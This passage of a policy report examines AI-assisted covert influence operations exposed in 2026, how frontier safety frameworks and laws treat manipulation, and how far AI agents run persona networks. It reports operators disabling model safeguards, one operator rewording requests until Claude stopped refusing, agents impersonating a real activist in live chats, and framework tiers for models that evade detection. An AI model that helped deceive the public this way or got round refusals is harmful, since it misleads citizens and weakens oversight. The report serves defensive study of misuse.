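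Investigators then had to check which of the operators' claims were true. In one report, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima in May 2026 and told schools by email to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event at a school, and OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. After one Polish news report, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

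In other cases, the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned that their reports "cannot be taken at face value", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of the activities they took credit for had already been linked to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Prigozhin's network. One was a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI couldn't establish whether Politology was behind Dark Clark.

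OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to the relevant authorities and published its findings on 8 October, about five months after the Peruvian hoax began. It rated the operation Category 5, its first at that level, because a politician had responded in public.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, as many people do, and that this helped get them caught. OpenAI learned much of what it knew because the operators did their internal paperwork in ChatGPT, so operators who used it only to correct an occasional paragraph would reveal far less.

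### How far the operations reached

The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT more directly. They invented seven journalists and used the model to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) that one of the supposed journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelancer, but Instagram's account information placed his account in Iran. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

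The table compares OpenAI's ratings for activity the company reported between June and October 2026. "Tech and Tariffs" is OpenAI's name for the China-linked group that criticised American technology policy.

| Activity | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Short comments and political cartoons | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Batches of comments in English and Persian | 2 |
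| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting a website | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Reports to superiors | 5 |

The operation with the widest reach used ChatGPT mainly for office work, while those that used it to write short comments reached almost nobody. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and it finds that operations that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. It said that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Linvill thought AI mattered more in the Iranian case, because it helped the operators write English that legitimate outlets would publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have found this much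 harder a few years earlier.

People directed the work in all of these cases. OpenAI has therefore shown that it can find some human-run operations that use its models, but these cases are much less informative about how it would handle an autonomous one.

A ban also doesn't remove what an operation has already published. The Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the Iranian articles, took down the invented authors' pages. But when NPR reported on the case, one persona's posts were still in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. The articles had been appearing since July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's report.

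Banned operators can also switch to another AI supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, exposed by its rival Anthropic, that was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Lautman cites invoices that outside researchers found in July 2026, which show that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some operators may not need a supplier, because they can run open-weight models on their own machines. This approach was emphasised in the strategy of a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations", one of the four covert operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

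### Harmful manipulation without tiers

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework leaves out influence operations, but the newer framework includes them under "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks. OpenAI defines this as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

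The other three risks are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI divides each into three tiers and gives examples of what a model at each tier can do. In the top tier for cyber offence, a model can direct its own campaign, adapt to defences and keep going without human help. In the top tier for loss of control, a model can work alone for long periods, acquire resources and avoid detection. A model with those abilities might also be good at running a persona network, but OpenAI's examples concern hacking and escape from human control.

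Harmful manipulation has a heading in the same part of the document but no tiers. OpenAI writes there that its approach "remains exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and may change substantially. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but says it is still at an early stage with harmful manipulation.

The missing tiers matter because OpenAI uses tiers much as it uses the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. It tests for them before release and reviews them again when it judges how much risk remains. OpenAI still has a general rule that it says will stop it deploying a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, so in principle it could delay a model because of manipulation. But it has not described any manipulation ability that would require a delay, so the decision would depend on its leaders' judgement at the time.

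A large operation could also prompt a new assessment after release. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its published risk report if it has reason to think that something, such as a serious incident, has seriously undermined the report's conclusions. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

### Monitoring instead of testing

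OpenAI justifies leaving out the tiers by arguing that many manipulation risks, including influence operations, are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", and that this is better than testing models before deployment. Later in the document, OpenAI says only that monitoring "may" be best.

The 2026 cases support the argument. Dark Clark reached further than any other operation OpenAI had disrupted, yet its operators mostly wanted help with memos. No sensible test would block a model's release because it could write a good memo. The users' identities and the content of the memos revealed the operation, and OpenAI could learn these only from customers' use of the product. Monitoring can also catch operations early. One of the groups banned in June had uploaded a plan for building credible personas and keeping backup accounts, and OpenAI found no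 sign that its posts had spread beyond its own activity. In August, OpenAI considered the Burke Institute more important for the infrastructure its operators had built than for its small audience.

The argument that the field is still new is less convincing. OpenAI had already graded several models for persuasion under its 2023 framework. It also wrote three tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory. Uncertainty would justify rough tiers for manipulation, with a warning that they might change, but it doesn't explain why there are none.

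A developer can both test a model and monitor its use. OpenAI does both for hacking, which, like influence operations, depends on who is using the model, since a security team and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Its cyber tests of Astra led it to require stronger safeguards before release. Developers can use such tests to judge how much monitoring they will need. If a model could run hundreds of personas at once, investigators who took months to piece together an operation would be too slow, and it would be useful to know that before release.

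Monitoring also misses an unknown number of operations. OpenAI has caught thirty in two and a half years, or one a month, but those may have been unusually careless.

OpenAI therefore has a good case against testing how persuasive a model's writing is. Its case against testing what a model can do on its own is weaker, because testers could examine that before release.

### The unfinished rewrite

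On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the plan alongside other changes, such as stronger monitoring during development and earlier security safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. It is meant to catch dangerous behaviour by OpenAI's models during development, so it would not reveal a customer's fake accounts.

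OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. It was still using the April 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Axios described changes concerning hacking, security and the alignment of OpenAI's models, but mentioned none concerning persuasion or influence operations. The problem that prompted the rewrite could not have arisen with persuasion, which has no threshold for a model to approach.

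The rewrite would be a good time to align the two frameworks, since OpenAI could reuse its existing definition of harmful manipulation. For now, neither framework requires OpenAI to test, before release, whether a model can run a persona network unaided.

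## How do other developers and the law treat manipulation by AI?

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. In July 2025, the European Union had published a code that commits AI developers to assess the same risk. Several other developers left manipulation out of the main documents that govern their releases, and California's law on advanced AI barely covers it.

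### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could heighten the risk of severe harm without safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a level for "harmful manipulation" and said it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Under the current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that Google has identified, and if additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected as a result.

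This definition is demanding because it excludes models that win agreement without changing what people do, and models that sway people only occasionally or only on trivial subjects. Google counts harm as additional if it exceeds what would happen without generative AI, so its model can reach the level even if a rival's model is equally manipulative. Google can consider the rival's model later, when it decides whether a release would add much risk.

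Google's reference to "interactions" suits a chatbot that misleads its own user, or a fake persona that befriends someone over weeks of private messages. It is a poorer fit for a network of personas whose posts thousands of people read without replying. Most people who saw the Internet Research Agency's tweets never talked to the accounts that posted them. Google could read "interactions" broadly enough to include these readers, but the wording suggests conversation.

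Google's definition doesn't mention autonomy. Google says its risk assessments will necessarily look at general abilities such as agency and tool use, so its testers could consider whether a model can run accounts by itself. But a model would not reach the level by running a thousand personas without help if it persuaded nobody, and it could reach the level by manipulating people very effectively even if a human operator had to start every conversation.

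Google tests for its levels before it first releases a new frontier model. The testers give the model supporting software and extra computing power to approximate what others might build with it. They also set "alert thresholds" below each level, so that staff have time to prepare a response before a later model reaches that level. Once a model reaches a misuse level, Google requires a safety case before outside release, which is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that safeguards have made the risk acceptably low.

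A Google DeepMind representative described a new set of manipulation evaluations that includes human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI's last persuasion tests under its old framework involved only AI models, so Google's approach should give better evidence about effects on people. Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level.

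### What Google changed in 2026

Google revised the framework in April 2026, and version 3.1 is the latest that Google DeepMind lists. Google kept the manipulation level, still labels it "exploratory", and warns that it may change substantially. OpenAI gives nearly the same warning about harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework but has not written a threshold for it.

The main addition in version 3.1 was a set of lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google wrote one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human oversight, but none for manipulation. A model that made influence operations much cheaper, without making severe harm likely, would therefore not reach any threshold in the framework.

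Google also raised the security it recommends for models at any of its misuse levels. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to a baseline from the research institute RAND. Google did not recommend stronger security for manipulation because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. OpenAI had also cited society's defences when it removed persuasion from its framework, but Google used the argument only to decide how heavily to guard the model's parameters.

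*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the lower thresholds but criticises Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The post gives the example of weapons, where the definitions of the two levels are almost identical. This lack of explanation may matter more for manipulation, because people can count the casualties of a chemical attack, but Google would have to judge for itself whether a stolen election is severe. The post also notes that Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed", without saying when.

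### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks that affect a whole society or market. The Code of Practice, completed on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

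The Code's signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four. The Code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Its particular concerns are extended conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

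An influence operation fits this definition better than it fits Google's. The consultancy using two thousand fake personas to oppose a trade treaty would be targeting a large population by deception, and this definition doesn't require anyone to show that the posts could kill people or destroy property.

MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* quotes an earlier definition that tied large-scale manipulation to capabilities "such as autonomy, persuasion and manipulation". The final definition mentions persuasion and deception but not autonomy, which the Code instead includes in a general list of model capabilities that signatories consider when they look for risks. A developer can therefore treat autonomy as something that makes manipulation worse, but the Code does not single it out.

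The drafters also changed how much of the risk assessment was compulsory. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), legislators who had negotiated the AI Act objected that a draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They warned that this might lead to harms such as foreign interference and election manipulation. The final Code fixes only four systemic risks in advance, but signatories must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

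European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls this a step in the right direction but finds the language too abstract to act on. It points out that the Code mentions democratic processes only under harmful manipulation, and it asks for a list of concrete threats to elections, such as vote suppression. Such a list would also help developers choose what to test, since "distortion of beliefs" could cover almost anything from flattery to forged ballots.

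### What signatories must do, and what the Commission can enforce

For each of the four risks, a signatory writes scenarios of how its model could cause harm, tests the model, estimates the risk and monitors use after release. It must set criteria for how much risk is acceptable and use them to decide whether to go ahead. Before putting the model on the market, the signatory sends a report on all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The signatory must also keep the report up to date and report serious incidents.

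OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is hard to reconcile with these duties. The company argues that monitoring after release is better than testing before it, but the Code lists model evaluations and monitoring as separate steps in the analysis of every identified risk. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office met with signatories in July 2026 and discussed how information from real-world use could complement tests before release, which implies that the tests would still take place.

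Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of an American non-profit's comparison of AI companies, says signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each identified risk. OpenAI has tiers with such thresholds for cyber offence but none for manipulation. Google has a threshold for manipulation, but it uses the word "substantially", which is hard to call measurable until Google attaches a number to it.

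The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Both must still meet the Act's requirements if their models carry systemic risk.

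The Commission could much more easily challenge a developer for failing to assess whether its model could run a covert influence campaign than for setting a very high threshold for concern. A developer with a high threshold could reply that the EU has not set one.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic addresses manipulation in a document written for regulators, not in its main safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but none for influence operations. Anthropic says the policy covers catastrophic risks, while its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns.

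The implied reason is severity, as it was at OpenAI, but Anthropic defines catastrophic risks differently, as harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", without specifying a number of deaths or dollars. A campaign that prevented several large countries from holding a credible election could arguably meet that description. Anthropic has not explained why it set no threshold for such a case.

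The second document is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025 to satisfy California's law. Anthropic initially listed its risk categories as cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026 it had added harmful manipulation, and it said the framework had tiers for evaluating models against these categories. The EU Code is the most likely reason for the addition, since California's law does not require it and Anthropic had announced that it intended to sign the Code.

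The GovAI researcher thinks OpenAI and Anthropic did not need separate compliance frameworks and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write one. Google covers manipulation, along with weapons and hacking, in the framework it wrote for itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic cover it only in the documents that the law requires. The drawback of their approach is that a change in the law could remove the main reason for covering manipulation.

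In practice, Anthropic handles influence operations much as OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists them among seven areas in which its investigators disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026. The company also tests its models in simulated conversations in which a user works step by step towards a covert campaign. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations and Claude Opus 4.7 in 94%.

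Before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. Developers can therefore test for this kind of autonomy before release, but no threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends on this test's result.

Anthropic did not ask legislators for such a threshold either. In June 2026 it proposed letting governments block dangerous releases, and it identified four kinds of catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists them as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development.

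### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not influence operations. The version listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates from July 2025. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's, so it is unsurprising that both frameworks omit influence operations. The omission matters more for Meta because it has released open-weight models and can't fall back on monitoring how customers use them.

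Microsoft's February 2025 framework covers weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy". The last category concerns a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, particularly AI research, rather than manipulation. Microsoft limits the framework to national security threats and large-scale public safety threats, and handles other harms through its general responsible AI programme.

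xAI's framework of August 2025 has numerical limits, which are rare in these documents. They cover biological and chemical weapons and loss of control. For loss of control, xAI measures how often a model lies under pressure and requires a rate below one in two. That is a test of the model's honesty towards the person using it. In an influence operation the model may be perfectly honest with its operator while it deceives everyone else.

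Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed research institute, takes manipulation more seriously than most of the American companies. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, that includes large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among its main risks. The framework has a "yellow line", an early warning at which the developer should strengthen safeguards, and a "red line", which marks a risk the developer should not accept. In tests published the same month, the laboratory placed most of the models it examined between the two lines for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at influencing people. OpenAI had reached a broadly similar judgement when it rated its own models Medium.

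OpenAI's framework does not bind Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba as of November 2025, although all three release open-weight models.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

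The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

An influence operation fits every part of this definition poorly. Losing a referendum does not count as death or property loss. Campaigns tend to run for months, which makes it difficult to identify a single incident. If false rumours led to a riot that killed 60 people, the definition still would not cover it, because spreading rumours is not on the list of conduct. The consultancy's campaign against the trade treaty would fall outside the law even if AI agents made every decision.

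The law could cover the same software if its owner used it for fraud. For example, if unsupervised AI agents ran a network of fake investors and cheated savers out of more than $1 billion, that could count as theft, provided a court accepted it as one incident. California's legislators made autonomy part of a legal definition, but they tied it to hacking and ordinary crimes.

Other American law mostly concerns operators, not the models they use. The Regulatory Review's August 2026 essay *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* explains that prosecutors bring individual cases under laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents. The Federal Election Commission can regulate candidates and their agents but not a foreign state or a private firm that runs fake personas from abroad. Some states, including California, require automated accounts to identify themselves,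 but covert operators are unlikely to comply. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

The essay contrasts this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risk of information manipulation every year and give approved researchers access to data. It also acknowledges that a similar American law would be hard to write because the Constitution protects anonymous political speech. A threshold in a safety framework largely avoids that problem because it restricts what a company releases, not what people may say.

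### The documents compared

None of the manipulation triggers in the table depends on autonomy. Where a document describes a trigger, that trigger depends on persuasive effect, and sometimes also on who the targets are or what is at stake.

| Document | Does it include manipulation or influence operations? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | No | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | None; no tiers |
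| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Yes, as exploratory | Persuasive effect and setting |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for all signatories to the safety chapter | Each developer sets its own; the definition combines persuasive effect and setting |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Tiers, not described in Anthropic's summary |
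| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | No | None |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | No | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, framework of July 2025 | Yes | Persuasive effect |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No | None; autonomy counts only for cyberattacks and certain crimes |

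## How much of an influence operation can AI agents run by themselves?

AI agents can run fake accounts, write posts and answer real people without a person approving each step. But in every documented case people chose the aim, and there is little public evidence that agents judge a campaign's results and change its strategy on their own. The evidence also varies in quality. Anthropic can read what its customers asked its model Claude to do, and Meta can see how accounts behaved on its platforms, but the boldest claims about autonomy come from officials who spoke anonymously.

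### Early cases in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic's first threat report described a commercial influence service that used Claude to help steer more than 100 personas. Claude wrote text and decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. At the Internet Research Agency, employees on shift had made those choices. The service's clients still determined what the personas argued for.

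In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. An institute linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, had set it up in 2010. According to Defense One (2025), the researchers said GoLaxy had worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, though there was no public confirmation that the government controlled it directly. GoLaxy used a system called "GoPro" to spread content on social media.

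According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the documents suggest that GoLaxy used AI to mine social media profiles and create personas that adapted their messages to each audience. One of its tools was an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GoLaxy had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders.

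GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not released. GoLaxy allegedly used its personas to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law and before Taiwan's election in January 2024. DeepSeek did not release its reasoning model until January 2025, so that model can't have run either campaign. The documents may describe what GoLaxy was building or selling more accurately than what it had done.

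### Meta's findings in August 2026

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers influence networks that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram. All of them used generative AI, for anything from a profile photo to automated production of text, images and video. A year earlier, Meta had seen AI-generated content only occasionally, mostly from the best-resourced groups.

Some networks used AI to make each persona more complete. The Russian network behind the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI also exposed, gave its invented analysts matching photos, biographies and videos in which they spoke to the camera. Only about 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

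Meta's main example of automation is a commercial operation in Israel, probably working for several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators ran main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts posted AI-written comments that fitted each post, making the main accounts look more popular and extending their reach. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts.

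In this operation, the automated accounts only supported accounts that people had designed, though this work would otherwise have needed a large staff. Meta says the operators chose the message for each country, promoting partisan content in Togo and anti-immigrant content in Britain.

### Agents for every stage

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) describes more extensive automation. It reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents on Chinese open-weight models and used them to run campaigns with minimal human involvement. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then quickly filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had turned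 off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

The officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating their messages. The people who knew about the campaigns considered them crude. A syndicated version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that investigators found state backing for the Chinese and Iranian campaigns and traced two Israeli ones to private companies.

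"Every stage" may be too strong. The officials' range covers making accounts, producing content and posting it, but does not clearly include measuring the response or changing the plan, which were separate jobs at the Internet Research Agency. Someone also had to decide what each campaign was for. Because the officials spoke anonymously, outsiders have to take much of what they said on trust.

The article supports the claim of autonomy by quoting Meta on systems that can produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but it leaves out Meta's next words, "per unit of output". The full phrase means that each comment takes very little human work, though people may still decide what the operation produces.

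### The Iranian campaign

The officials were especially concerned about the Iranian campaign. They said its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026.

Three weeks earlier, Meta had described what is probably the same network. It removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran. The personas included activists, students and graphic designers who claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme accounts, criticised Republicans and tagged real journalists and politicians to propose joint posts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

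If this is the same network, Meta's evidence confirms its origin, targets and audience but not its autonomy. In describing the case, Meta attributes the work to "operators", says AI generated only some of the content, and doesn't mention agents. Officials may know more, since intelligence agencies might have seen the software behind the accounts, while Meta mainly sees what the accounts do. A few people could manage 35 accounts by hand, so the network's size doesn't show whether agents ran it.

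### IntelEye's account

The public evidence of autonomy is better for IntelEye, one of the two Israeli companies, because one of its founders described its use of agents on the record. Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware company the United States has blacklisted, founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv in 2023.

According to a US security official quoted in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts and comments about Israel's coming national election and posted content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

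The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* article relays a different version from the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given autonomous agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and were not very successful. Sellek said the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had used DeepSeek for defensive research, to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse.

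The official and Sellek agree that agents controlled the accounts and used them to comment. They disagree about where the accounts came from, which affects how much of the operation AI carried out. If IntelEye bought them, people had obtained the accounts before the agents started, but if the agents created them, they also automated a stage that used to take staff a lot of time.

Sellek's figures also suggest that the campaigns were crude, since nine out of ten accounts didn't work. But he had a reason to play down the results, because a failed experiment looks less like a service for sale. The claim that this was defensive research is hard to check. Posting on both sides of an argument could fit a test, an attempt to inflame the debate or work for different clients. Whatever the purpose, real users could read the agents' comments during an election campaign and had no way of knowing about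 any test.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic reported nine influence operations in September 2026. It presented them as notable and novel cases, so they don't show what a typical operation looks like. The evidence for what the AI did is unusually direct because Anthropic could examine the operators' requests. But Anthropic couldn't see what happened to content after it left Claude, so it relied on public research and other companies' data for that.

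In five of the operations, Claude did office or newsroom work under people's direction. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic chose topics and talking points for a radio station, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. The operator also had Claude draft staff contracts and recommend which employees to keep. People producing content for Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor. Three accounts aligned with the Iranian state used it to write campaign plans, operating manuals and personas.

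An operator in Kenya chose a political message before asking Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts. Another operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, loaded the same instructions into hundreds of sessions. That operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and used Claude to profile members of the European Parliament and write testimony for others to deliver at the United Nations.

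The other four operations were more automated, though at different stages.

A French advertising agency used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites. Its system prompted Claude for them in a fixed format and sometimes turned one real news story into versions with opposite political slants. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on and promoted them. According to Anthropic, the network's political positions depended on who was paying.

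In Malaysia, an operation that Anthropic traced to a Turkish technology company used Claude to build software for managing about 1,000 fake accounts. The software tracked likes and views, so it automated part of the measuring stage. But a user decided how many artificial views each target should receive, in one case requesting a million on the prime minister's account. The software recorded view counts in the millions for a senior official, but these were the operators' own figures, which Anthropic couldn't verify.

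One person in rural Bangladesh ran the third operation, which promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. A program repeatedly prompted Claude, which returned 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image prompts each time. The output passed through cloud folders and was turned into audio and video, and a script scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 runs of the program, and described the operation as semi-autonomous. A system that queues videos weeks ahead needs little supervision, but it can't respond to what viewers say in the meantime.

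The fourth operation gave an agent more discretion. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators shared an agent platform that kept long-term instructions in memory, including approved sources and banned words, so the agent could keep producing content without someone directing each session. One operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

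Even this operation had a committee that approved content, editors who sent it to managers for review, and operators who updated the agent's instructions over time. The agent could answer a contact by itself, but people decided what it should promote and what it must avoid.

The more automated operations did not reach the largest audiences. Anthropic put the French, Malaysian and Iranian opposition networks in Category 2 and the Bangladeshi one in Category 3 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which OpenAI also uses. The highest rating it gave was Category 4, for the operation in the Central African Republic, which had a radio station. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that it is still uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion.

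### Which models the operators used

Operators have used both hosted models and open-weight ones. The nine operations in Anthropic's report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its more powerful Fable or Mythos models. The Israeli network that Meta removed connected to an AI company's service, which Meta didn't name. IntelEye confirmed that it had used DeepSeek. The evidence that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns used Chinese models comes from officials.

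Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* that open models allow a new level of autonomy because no company can shut them down. This is mainly independence from the developer, and it doesn't mean that the agents need less direction from their operator. The Bangladeshi program and the Iranian opposition's agent both did long stretches of work on Claude, a closed model, before Anthropic banned the accounts.

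Open-weight models may still make it easier to leave agents unattended, because operators can remove the safeguards that cause refusals. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused some requests, and the operator had to negotiate milder wording to continue. If a model refuses during an automated campaign, the work can stop until a person steps in.

Smaller models may be enough for some of the work. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of a persona. It adds that these models remain untested in coordinated campaigns outside the laboratory.

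The known cases are weak evidence of which kind of model influence operations use more often, because operations that use open-weight models become public only if a platform, an intelligence agency or a leak exposes them.

### Managed personas and adaptive swarms

Schroeder and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous "AI swarms" conducting influence operations at scale. This appears to conflict with the officials' account, but they define a malicious swarm narrowly, as several agents with lasting roles or identities that coordinate, divide up the work and adapt to what happens. They distinguish this from using AI to produce content and from running synthetic personas under central management.

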